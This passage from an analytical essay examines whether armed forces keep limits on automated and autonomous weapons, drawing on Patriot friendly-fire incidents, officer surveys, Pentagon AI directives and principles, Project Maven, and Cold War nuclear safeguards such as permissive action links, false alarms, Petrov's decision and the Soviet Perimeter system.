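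Other reforms went more slowly. The Army accepted that the system is not always right, added oversight of engagement decisions, and began teaching trainees how to question the system's classification of a track. It did not make training substantially longer, and it kept moving soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. In later tests of software upgrades, crews still made similar mistakes, particularly when a test departed from its script. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". American missile defences had operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", but in his experience developers and users would say they had met it when there was little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

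Armed forces now adopt rules that require a person at the console, but such a rule does little to prevent friendly fire if the person lacks the time, training or separate information to disagree with the machine. The British recommendations were accordingly mundane. The board of inquiry asked for research into how the Tornado's transponder fails and for closer coordination over the use of airspace. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed its report, added a transponder check between every aircraft and a controller after take-off, and a cockpit warning that works for every kind of transponder failure.

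### Soldiers make the same mistake

People also fire on their own side. In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18F from its own carrier group over the Red Sea, as Janes describes in its account of the Navy's investigations. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and a near miss to many problems, some of them systemic. On March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, but later reporting in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* suggests that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot fired the missiles by mistake.

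Ray Ramos's essay about his Ranger platoon's 2009 firefight in Afghanistan is unusual because he argues for human judgment from a case in which his own failed. The platoon had been fighting for 20 hours in the mountains of Khowst when he learned from intercepted radio traffic that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that it was his decision and his responsibility.

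Ramos grants that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he objects to letting it decide. In his view, close combat on the ground depends on inferring intent. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Soldiers weigh context and behaviour, whereas software compares pixels with learned patterns. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes, and he doesn't expect more data or computing power to fix this.

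His own story is weak evidence that people judge better in such places. The reports he received all agreed and were all wrong, as were the matching reports about the F/A-18. Software with the same inputs would probably have recommended firing too, though with better inputs it might not have. One platoon's mistake can't settle the question either way. That would require comparing how often soldiers and machines misidentify targets under the same conditions.

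How cluttered a battlefield is depends on who else is there that day as well as on the terrain. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the open ocean or "structured airspace", and Horowitz's rule of thumb about clean battlefields is similar. But both Patriot shootdowns happened in the air, which Ramos calls low-clutter and predictable. The sky over Iraq in 2003 held thousands of friendly aircraft, some with broken transponders and one in a place where a false track had appeared.

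People also make mistakes by distrusting a machine that is right. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had rightly distrusted a computer warning of an American missile launch and decided not to pass it on. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that people who call for a human in the loop presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. But the human in the loop may instead reject a correct output, as the *Vincennes* crew did.

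Commanders who want to prevent friendly fire have reason to limit where and when a system may fire by itself, and to find better ways to tell friend from foe. They have reason to require a person's approval every time only if that person adds information or caution that the system lacks.

### Someone to answer for it

Bradley's other reason was legal. He said that a commander who uses force has to trust that it will stay within the law of armed conflict, and that machines "can't be held accountable". Officers have a personal interest in this as well as a moral one. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) expects that if a war went badly because leaders had followed a machine's advice, they would face consequences ranging from censure to removal from command. The risk of losing a command over a strike gives an officer good reason to want to know beforehand what the weapon will do.

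In the Patriot cases, having a person at the console gave investigators someone to identify but produced little accountability. Three airmen died and Central Command disciplined nobody. An Army board had recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order about the launchers, saying he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought that unfair, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. If he is right, the people most responsible were those who wrote the classification criteria, shortened the training and ignored the warnings in the 1990s, and it is hard to discipline people for decisions spread over a decade.

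Limits meant to preserve responsibility would work better if they applied earlier. A monograph published in January by the US Army War College Press (2026) argues that the Pentagon focuses too much on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon, and that policy should define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement. Under that approach, an investigator of the F/A-18 shootdown would ask who put the batteries in automatic mode, and what they knew about the traffic overhead, before asking who could have aborted the missile.

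Bell (2025), a fellow of the Army War College, argues from the precedents of unrestricted submarine warfare, landmines and "signature" drone strikes, which target people whose behaviour fits a pattern without establishing who they are. He finds the same problems in each, including less human control, trouble telling combatants from civilians, and weaker accountability. The examples are useful but don't quite isolate the effect of autonomy, because in the submarine and drone cases accountability weakened even though people still made every decision to fire.

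Investigations that held someone with real authority accountable for a failed AI-assisted strike would be good evidence that armed forces value responsibility for its own sake. Insisting on human approval but never holding the approvers or their superiors to account would be evidence against this, and would suggest that approval might mainly protect the institution. Some commanders may even find automation convenient because it lets them blame the machine, an excuse Ashton Carter imagined and rejected.

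### Part of the job

Some officers would object to handing over the decision to kill even if the machine were accurate and someone were accountable for it. Ramos comes close to this view, as does *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a 2025 commentary in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. The commentary argues that using a machine can matter morally even if the machine doesn't decide the way a person does, because it takes over a role that people had understood to rest on human judgment, and that change needs scrutiny.

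The commentary is a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023), who argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an idealised soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real soldiers are often nothing like this, and Ramos's platoon, 20 hours into a battle and at up to 10,000 feet, is a fair example. But an officer who regards the decision as his duty can accept Heller's point and still object to handing it to a machine, just as most doctors would object to being replaced by a machine that made slightly fewer mistakes.

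Professional identity can also make limits a matter of self-interest. Lushenko notes that armed forces tend to be conservative about new technology, particularly when it threatens their culture and missions. A service that sees itself as a body of pilots or infantrymen may find ethical reasons to keep those roles. But professional identity can also lead commanders to support AI. Bradley told the same conference that he wanted "Geeks with Guns", operators who are both lethal and fluent in the software.

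If identity were the main motive, officers would resist AI however well it worked. Researchers have gathered some evidence on this, mostly in the United States.

### What officers and cadets tell researchers

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army War College and the Naval War College, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. The services choose their future generals and admirals from such groups. Each officer read nine short scenarios in which the Army uses a new AI technology in a large war against a peer adversary, and rated how much they trusted the technology. The scenarios varied nine features at random, including the AI's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. This let Lushenko estimate the effect of each feature separately.

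| Feature of the AI | Average trust (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Highest precision | 0.70 |
| Middle precision | 0.62 |
| Lowest precision | 0.59 |
| Used to collect intelligence | 0.68 |
| Used to protect forces | 0.66 |

The officers trusted AI less for strikes than for collecting intelligence. They trusted it more when people kept some control than when it was fully autonomous, and more when it was subject to international regulation. The effect of precision is what one would expect from commanders who mainly want predictable weapons. Because precision varied separately from human control, the preference for control suggests that some officers care about it for reasons other than accuracy. They may also have assumed that a person would catch errors the precision figure didn't cover.

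The finding about international regulation fits poorly with the position of the officers' own government, since the United States has been resisting binding rules in Geneva. Lushenko suggests that broad oversight may help spread the blame for unintended harm, so officers might want rules partly to protect themselves.

The survey's sample was small and came from two American colleges, and the officers answered before the war with Iran and before today's AI models. The survey also measured trust, not support for limits. In the commentary *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) wrote that service members questioned the merits of working with machines in such a war. The survey's averages look more favourable, since even the least precise AI scored above the midpoint of the scale.

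Kahn and colleagues studied younger people and recorded their behavior as well as their opinions. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had at most ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave a recommendation that was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

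The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the civilians. They were also more responsive to evidence of the adviser's quality. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was human or AI made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that cadets were less prone to automation bias. In the attitude questions, the cadets were more excited about AI than the civilians but also more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, by about 7 percentage points, while the civilians agreed by about 27.

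This result is encouraging for anyone who hopes soldiers will question their software, but part of it has a simpler explanation. The cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right, while the civilians got 52%, little better than guessing between two answers, and people who are good at a task have less reason to take advice about it. The cadets also volunteered in return for a small amount of course credit, the groups were surveyed three years apart, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the civilians. The researchers say they cannot prove that West Point's training made the difference. Judging a picture in ten seconds is also different from serving in a Patriot crew that believes a missile is coming at it.

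Evidence from other countries is thinner. Lushenko cites a 2025 study in which senior British officers weighed largely the same factors as the Americans. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, his account of his own survey, mentions research on Australian and Korean soldiers but calls it more descriptive than experimental, so it can't show what causes a soldier to trust or distrust a machine. Across the surveys, officers' trust depends on testing, precision and purpose, with some additional preference for human control. These findings don't support the idea that officers reject AI as a matter of identity. None of the published results show how much speed officers would give up, or how many missed targets they would accept, in exchange for human control.

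### The case that caution loses

Some in the American defence world think the limits slow forces down too much, because every human approval takes time and an enemy who does without it may shoot first. Carter rejected a "man in the loop" rule partly because machines are meant to act faster than people. The Pentagon's present leadership has made speed a priority. Air defence soldiers can already respond rapidly to ballistic missiles, and Defense.info's *Army ADA Faces the Future* argues that their rules need to change to allow the same against cruise missiles and aircraft, with AI helping to tell threats apart.

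Others hold that limits can also lead to civilian deaths. David Deptula is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who leads the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, he calls international efforts to overregulate or ban these weapons counterproductive, because experienced operators could use well-designed ones to apply force more ethically. T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, has argued that armed forces have a duty to use AI to reduce civilian casualties, according to Lushenko's summary. If either man is right about what the technology can do, a commander who values the law and civilian life should want fewer limits.

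Even Hawley, a sharp internal critic of Patriot, accepts part of the argument about speed. If an enemy fires many ballistic missiles at once, he writes, operators who approve each shot, or who interfere too much, could be overwhelmed. Patriot's record in 2003 supports him. Its crews engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The Air Force then took over approval of every shot. The delay would often have been too long to stop a ballistic missile, but it did no harm because Iraq fired no more of them.

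How much harm it does to wait for human approval depends on how long the commander has. The delay may be disastrous against a salvo that lands in minutes, but it matters little in a raid that planners have prepared for days. Bradley's remarks were about special operations, where troops more often choose when to strike, so his caution and the air defenders' impatience may both be right for their own work, even when the law and the technology are the same.

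Commanders can change how much control they give a system during a war. A Patriot battery could run automatically while missiles are arriving in large numbers and return to semi-automatic mode when nearly everything in the sky is friendly. The Defense Science Board wanted a protocol with more operator control for later wars in which crews would face missiles and aircraft at once. But switching modes works only if everyone in the chain of command knows which mode the battery is in. On April 2, 2003, the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" apparently did not know the battery's mode.

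## What do defence ministries gain politically from limits?

The Air Force restricted Patriot crews in 2003 to protect its own pilots, and it didn't need a public document to do that. When a defence ministry publishes a limit, it is also addressing legislators, allied governments, engineers and rivals, and it can gain a lot from their reactions. The limit may still be sincere, because a ministry can want both safe weapons and good publicity, but the published text alone is weak evidence of restraint.

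### Rules that help weapons get approved

In the decade before Directive 3000.09, much of the resistance to autonomous weapons came from inside the armed forces. ICRAC describes a 2003 meeting at which senior Navy and Pentagon lawyers objected that robots could not comply with the law of war and said they did not expect ever to be able to approve one. In the mid-2000s Lockheed Martin was developing small drone missiles for the Air Force and the Army that would find and attack targets such as tanks or people unaided. The services cancelled both projects amid legal, ethical and technical doubts. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, in a report Carter had commissioned as an under secretary, complained of "material obstacles" within the department to accepting autonomy.

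A written procedure can weaken resistance like this, because a lawyer who could otherwise withhold approval indefinitely has to explain which of the listed criteria the weapon fails. ICRAC argued that the 2012 directive overrode the military's long-standing reluctance and signalled to developers and vendors that the Pentagon was serious about autonomous weapons.

Officials and advisers have also said, approvingly, that limits can help the military adopt AI. When Kathleen Hicks signed the 2023 revision, she said it would help keep the department on the "cutting edge" of both deploying new systems and safety, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, was more explicit in *AI Principles*, the 2019 report behind the Pentagon's five ethical principles. It wrote that it did not mean to "restrict the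 Department's capabilities" and wanted the principles to enable the use of AI. It also recommended sorting uses of AI by risk, so that the department could adopt mature technology quickly where little could go wrong and focus its scrutiny on the rest.

Carter made a broader version of the argument in his 2022 essay. He wrote that Americans came to trust industrially produced food because the government set safety standards, and that continent-wide markets might otherwise have developed more slowly. He thought the "political practicality" of deploying AI likewise depended on some form of accountability.

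The 2012 directive did not have this effect in its first ten years, when no part of the department triggered the full review. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, found that some Pentagon leaders had treated the directive as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade". Scharre told C4ISRNET in 2019 that the directive laid out a process but no overarching policy guidance, so developers had little idea what their leaders wanted. He later inferred from the many clarifications in the 2023 text that people in the department had been asking for more guidance.

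There is good evidence that the 2023 text was meant to speed up adoption, but little evidence that it did. The obvious measure would be how many weapons the services submitted for review before and after the revision, but the Pentagon does not publish the number submitted after it.

There is also reason to discount some of the statements. When Horowitz argued in 2025 that the directive placed no undue burden on the services, he acknowledged that the Trump administration could revise or replace it. Someone who wants a safety rule to survive under leaders who value speed has a strong incentive to tell those leaders that the rule makes their forces faster. The claim may still be true, but officials would probably make it about any limit they hoped to keep.

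### Something softer than a treaty

Campaigners suspect that governments adopt voluntary rules so that they can refuse binding ones. The suspicion goes back to November 2012, when Carter signed the directive two days after Human Rights Watch called for a ban. In *Terminating the Terminator* (January 2013), the ethicist Wendell Wallach wrote that the directive should be read as an attempt to quell public concern and block restrictions on robotic weapons, though he allowed that the two documents might have only their timing in common.

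ICRAC, which criticised the directive, supplies the best evidence against him. It dates the start of the Pentagon's drafting group to the spring of 2011, 18 months before the directive came out, so Human Rights Watch's report cannot have prompted the directive. Officials may have foreseen a campaign, but if they meant to prevent one, they failed. Kahn thinks people who mistook the directive for a moratorium helped bring about the Stop Killer Robots coalition.

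The timing is much more suggestive in December 2021. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons were due to hold a review conference in Geneva from December 13 that might have chosen between a binding text and a voluntary one, and many of them wanted a treaty to ban or regulate autonomous weapons. At a preparatory meeting on December 2, the American official Josh Dorosin rejected a legally binding instrument and proposed a "non-binding code of conduct" instead, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). The conference ended without conclusive agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* lists Russia alongside the United States as preferring a code of conduct to a treaty.

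Fourteen months later the United States launched its Political Declaration, which was also voluntary. The department had revised its directive only weeks earlier, but the two dates have different explanations. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the department released the directive when it did because officials must reissue, update or cancel such documents every ten years. No such deadline applied to the declaration, so American officials chose when to launch it.

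The British case is weaker. The Ministry of Defence published its policy on autonomous weapons six months after the 2021 conference failed, but the policy accompanied a general AI strategy, so the timing proves little. In October 2026, 50 states led by Ireland, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict mandate to negotiate binding rules, with 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of them. Britain did not back the statement, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. That is evidence that Britain was reluctant to negotiate on those terms, but not that it wrote its own rules to avoid a treaty.

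Russia, by comparison, has lately made little use of soft alternatives to a treaty. Løvold reports that it blocked the agenda on the first day of the November 2026 conference. According to Jurist, Russia cited its own 2024 paper, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and proceed by consensus. Every party has a veto in this forum, so a government that only wants to stop a treaty can block it without offering an alternative.

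The United States had the same veto, so it presumably wanted something more from a code of conduct. It may have wanted to avoid looking obstructive to allies who favoured a treaty, or to give undecided governments an alternative to sign. If it wanted to draw undecided governments away from a treaty, it had limited success, because far more states now support a binding instrument, or are open to negotiating one, than had endorsed the declaration by late 2024.

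American policy since 2025 also complicates the suspicion that governments support voluntary rules mainly to avoid a treaty. The Trump administration still prefers voluntary rules to a treaty in Geneva, but elsewhere it has turned against non-binding texts on military AI, even as pressure for a treaty has grown. If the United States had valued voluntary rules mainly for that purpose, it would have kept supporting them. Either the new administration decided that its veto was enough to block a treaty, or the officials who promoted voluntary rules before 2025 also believed in them.

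### Google's engineers and the ethical principles

Ministries also need people who can refuse to work for them. In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video. In 2018 about 4,000 employees of Google, one of the contractors, signed a petition against the work. ITPro's *Google publishes ethical code for AI following Project Maven fallout* quotes their letter to the chief executive: "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Dozens of employees resigned, and Google declined to renew the contract.

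The usual account is that the protest led the Pentagon to adopt ethical principles, and that the principles brought the technology companies back. The first claim is better supported than the second.

Defence Secretary Jim Mattis asked the Defense Innovation Board for recommendations "following a revolt by workers at Google", according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*. The US Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* dates the start of the work to July 2018, about two months after the Google workers' petition. When the department adopted the resulting principles in February 2020, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, linked them to the dispute with Google. He told reporters that if the Pentagon had had the principles when it launched Maven, and had been open about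 its aims, "maybe we would have had a different outcome", according to AFP's *Pentagon adopts 'ethical principles' for artificial intelligence use* (2020).

The Pentagon had other reasons as well. Congress had told the official in charge of military AI to develop ethical policies, and the Defense Innovation Board described its work as supporting that instruction. In its longer supporting document, the board gave four reasons for acting: the high stakes of a poorly understood technology, a contest between democratic and authoritarian norms, trust inside and outside the department, and, last, collaboration with universities and companies, which it thought had been faltering for thirty years. The protest probably hastened work that the department would have done eventually.

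The choice of adviser was not necessarily also a response to Google. The board's chairman, Eric Schmidt, was the company's former chief executive, and in 2019 he was still a technical adviser to its parent company, Alphabet, according to Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019). But Carter, as defence secretary, had set up the board under Schmidt before Maven existed.

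The best evidence that the principles won companies back is Shanahan's statement that they were helping, and he had an obvious interest in that being true. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reports that other companies had already filled the gap Google left, so the Pentagon had found replacements before it adopted the principles. The principles also didn't give the protesters what they had asked for, since an engineer who wants no part in building weapons won't be satisfied by a promise that the weapons will be traceable and reliable. They might have reassured an engineer who would accept military work within limits, and perhaps Google's managers, but Shanahan's "maybe" depended on openness as well as ethics. The Pentagon's more recent dispute with the AI company Anthropic, over limits the company wanted on the use of its model, suggests that rules the department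 writes for itself don't satisfy every supplier.

The principles did little to slow the work the employees had objected to. The budget request for fiscal year 2021 included $800 million for Shanahan's centre and Project Maven (Klare, 2020, *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*). Shanahan said the principles were intentionally broad, so that specific restrictions would not handcuff soldiers and then go out of date. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman worried that they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", because so much depended on the word "appropriate".

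Some evidence weakens Suchman's reading. The board consulted more than 100 experts, including arms control activists and retired generals. It also held a classified session to test the principles against intelligence about how armed forces might use AI, which a public relations exercise would not have needed. The department also edited the board's text before adopting it. The board had proposed steps to "avoid" unintended bias, and the adopted version promises to "minimize" it. The board wanted people or software to be able to shut down systems that showed unintended "escalatory" behaviour, and the department dropped "escalatory". But the department also strengthened the text by replacing "should" with "will". Most of these edits loosened the text, but they suggest that somebody in the department expected to have to comply with it.

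### Voters and allies

In a May 2013 poll, Americans opposed autonomous weapons by two to one, according to ICRAC. People with military ties, including serving troops and their families, were more likely to be strongly opposed. A ministry therefore has to reassure its own troops as well as the general public. Nextgov reported in 2019 that the board's guidance was partly meant to show the public that military leaders took concerns about bias and accountability seriously.

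The 2012 directive is harder to explain as an attempt to calm voters. The Pentagon released it "without fanfare", in ICRAC's words, and Carter signed it the day before Thanksgiving. An official with that aim would have chosen a better day and publicised the directive more. Carter did imagine having to explain a mistaken airstrike to news cameras, which is a political worry as well as a moral one. But he was thinking about what he would have to say after an accident, and he gave this account ten years after signing the directive.

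Allies have practical reasons to ask about American rules, since an American Patriot battery killed two British airmen in 2003. Governments that host American forces must also answer to their own citizens if a foreign weapon on their territory fires at the wrong target. The Pentagon included officials from partner countries in the working group that helped the board with its principles, and the group met 13 times, but there is little evidence that allies' concerns shaped any particular limit.

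### Signals to rivals

In *America Must Shape the World's AI Norms*, four former American defence secretaries, including Carter and Cohen, urged the United States to lead the development of AI and shape its rules, warning that authoritarian governments would otherwise make the technology reflect their own values. Horowitz similarly describes the directive as a strong international signal and a role model for countries writing their own policies.

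Setting an example can influence undecided governments, but it does not bind a rival. Neither China nor Russia endorsed the Political Declaration. The clearest case of a rival matching an American limit with its own promise is the narrow 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear launch. The Defense Innovation Board recommended research on "positive-sum commitments between nations", meaning promises that leave both sides better off, but it also wrote that the Pentagon had a duty to preserve its technological advantage. A Chinese officer reading the document could reasonably conclude that the Americans wanted both to set the rules and to stay ahead.

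A rival learns very little from words alone, because a state that intends to break a promise can publish it as easily as one that intends to keep it. China's proposal to ban only weapons that no army is likely to want is an easy promise of this kind. A rival learns more from an act that would hurt a bluffing state, such as dismantling a capability or letting foreign observers watch a test. Even disclosure would help. Human Rights Watch (2023) argued that the Pentagon needed to be more transparent about its reviews to build trust, and a foreign general staff likewise cannot be reassured by reviews it knows nothing about.

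### Telling restraint from display

A ministry's actions after it publishes a limit are better evidence of its sincerity than the text. One sign is that the rule causes delays, requires spending or reduces military capability. Another is that the ministry changed or stopped a programme because of it. It also matters whether the rule outlasts the official who wrote it, but mainly if the rule has such drawbacks, because otherwise nobody has much reason to repeal it.

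These signs can mislead. If a rule works well, developers may never propose the weapon it forbids, and outsiders will see no cancelled programme. Programmes also end for other reasons. In 2009 the Pentagon cancelled the Army's Future Combat Systems, a plan for networked drones and robots whose estimated cost had reached as much as $300 billion. ICRAC mentions the programme as part of the military's retreat from autonomy, but the cost would have been reason enough to cancel it.

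The Air Force's 2003 restriction on Patriot does well on every count. It risked letting a missile through, immediately changed what crews did, and outlasted the commanders who imposed it. It offered little political credit, since it was an admission that an American weapon had been killing friendly pilots. The main reservation is that the Air Force was limiting the Army's weapon, which is easier than limiting its own.

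Directive 3000.09 has a more mixed record. It placed little visible burden on the military in its first decade, when there were no full reviews to delay anything. There is no public case of the Pentagon stopping a programme because of it, and the services had cancelled Lockheed Martin's target-hunting missiles years before it existed. But Just Security reports that doctrine and policy alone keep some weapons in service semi-autonomous, and in those cases the military is giving up a capability it has already paid for. It is unclear whether the directive is the reason or commanders would have insisted on this anyway.

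The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons survived three changes of administration, and the 2023 revision kept the wording of its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". But for most of that time the Pentagon had few weapons ready that the directive would have delayed. By June 2026, when Trump ordered the department to update it, Hegseth was pressing for AI weapons quickly, and keeping the senior reviews probably meant delaying weapons he wanted.

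## Have armed forces kept earlier limits on weapons and automation?

Older limits have been tested harder than Directive 3000.09 has so far. Some failed on the first day of a war, and others lasted through years of fighting. Armed forces resisted several of them, and in one case may have complied only on paper. The well-documented cases are few and mostly dramatic, so they are better evidence of how limits fail or hold than of how often they do.

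### Locks the generals did not want

Governments want nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and never otherwise. Feaver (2017), a political scientist, told the US Senate that measures that help with one demand can make the other harder to meet, which is known as the always/never dilemma. If a president authorises lower-ranking officers in advance to use nuclear weapons, an enemy can't prevent retaliation by striking first, but a confused officer might fire without good reason. Automation raises the same problem, because a machine that doesn't wait for people is harder for anyone to stop, including its owner.

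In the early 1960s, members of Congress worried about how firmly Americans controlled the US nuclear weapons spread across Europe, some of them with allied forces. The proposed remedy was the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon inert until someone enters the right code. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. According to Bellovin (2004), officers also resented the suggestion that the military couldn't be trusted and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. The engineers had first called the device a "prescribed" action link, and changed the word to "permissive" partly to appease the officers.

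President Kennedy overruled the objections. His order of June 6, 1962, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*, committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether in American or allied hands. Bellovin writes that the generals came to accept the locks because locked weapons could be placed closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them. The military therefore had its own reasons to keep a limit in Europe that civilians had imposed.

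Minuteman missiles, by contrast, sat in silos in the United States, where an enemy was unlikely to capture them, so a lock gave Strategic Air Command, which ran them, little except another way for a launch to fail. The US Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until a feasibility report was ready. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, later believed that the missiles had received their locks. But Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the command had set every code to eight zeros, and that his checklist required crews to check that nobody had dialled in anything else. By his account, this lasted until 1977.

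The Air Force contradicted Blair in 2014, telling Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Blair was describing his own duties, though nearly thirty years later, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying his account. If he was right, the locks restrained nobody, and the civilian who had wanted them did not find out for decades. An inspector who checked only that the locks were installed would have missed the problem.

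### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

American commanders also promised never to launch on a computer's warning alone. They kept that promise through a series of false alarms, though the alarms set off a good deal of activity.

On November 9, 1979, a false report of a Soviet attack entered the computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missiles. *False Alarm*, a memorandum to President Carter, explains that the system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* traces the error to routine testing on an overworked computer and reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was about to telephone the president when the warning turned out to be false.

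Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, took a similar call about a missile that a submarine had apparently launched off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, he wondered afterwards how to use the four or five minutes that would have remained.

Borning (1987) describes a false warning of missile attack on June 3, 1980. Displays at Strategic Air Command showed missiles coming from Soviet territory, then displays at the Pentagon showed missiles coming from submarines. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their B-52s to start the engines. Missile crews went on higher alert, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off in Hawaii. Meanwhile, the senior duty officers at three command centres discussed the warning for three minutes and decided it was not real. Three days later the computers produced almost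 the same false information. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers stopped the second alarm at a lower level, but some bomber crews had again started their engines.

Defence Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter that the automated parts of the system might mislead from time to time. He also assured him that there was no chance of anyone taking "irretrievable actions" because of ambiguous computer information, according to Time. The record supports him, since a bomber crew that has started its engines can shut them down. But his assurance did not cover the risk that a Soviet observer who saw American bombers and command aircraft preparing to fly would mistake a response to a computer fault for preparation for war.

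Unlike the Patriot crews of 2003, the officers in 1980 also had evidence that did not all come from one computer's output. The displays at different command centres contradicted each other, and the officers could ask whether the satellites and radars themselves had detected anything.

### Petrov's decision

The best-known false alarm occurred on the night of September 26, 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites. The satellites had formally entered service only nine months before. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), a computer algorithm reported one launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, enough to produce a "missile attack" warning. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the operators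 could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm the launches, and Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

His other reasons were that a surprise attack in peacetime seemed unlikely, that a real American attack would have involved far more than a handful of missiles, and that he knew the new system was unreliable. An investigation later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

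Podvig thinks the danger in the Petrov incident is "somewhat exaggerated", though many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The alarm had probably travelled automatically to the General Staff, where false alarms arrived fairly regularly, and he finds no evidence that anyone there was considering action. Even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, its next step would have been a preliminary command, which connects the launch system but launches nothing. After that, Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation.

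Another witness, General Varfolomei Korobushin, made the system sound more dangerous. A former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, he told the American interviewers Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, that the main aim had been to launch as soon as the Soviet Union detected an attack. But he also said that a satellite warning did not count as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first impact. On the night of Petrov's alarm, the radars would have had nothing to track, so he was probably not the last safeguard, though he was right and spared his superiors a dangerous quarter of an hour.

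His scepticism depended partly on how poor the technology was. Podvig concludes that operators generally expected the warning systems to malfunction and interpreted odd signals accordingly. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the rest recognised that the order was a mistake. An officer watching a system that almost never raised a false alarm might have been less ready to doubt it.

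### Perimeter, and the general who refused an automatic trigger

The Soviet Union went further than the United States towards automating a nuclear response. In the late 1970s its leaders began to fear that an American strike could kill them before they ordered retaliation, David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the period, told Daily Kos (2009). Engineers designed a backup called Perimeter, which some people nicknamed the Dead Hand. Podvig and *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describe roughly this sequence:

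1. In a crisis, the national leadership issues the preliminary command, which among other things gives a reserve command post permission to launch if certain conditions arise.
2. The reserve post checks whether it can still reach the leadership and the General Staff. If it can, it does nothing.
3. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as shock waves in the ground, light and radiation.
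4. If there have been explosions and the leadership is silent, officers in the reserve post can order the launch of special command rockets.
5. These rockets fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and codes. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their own crews.

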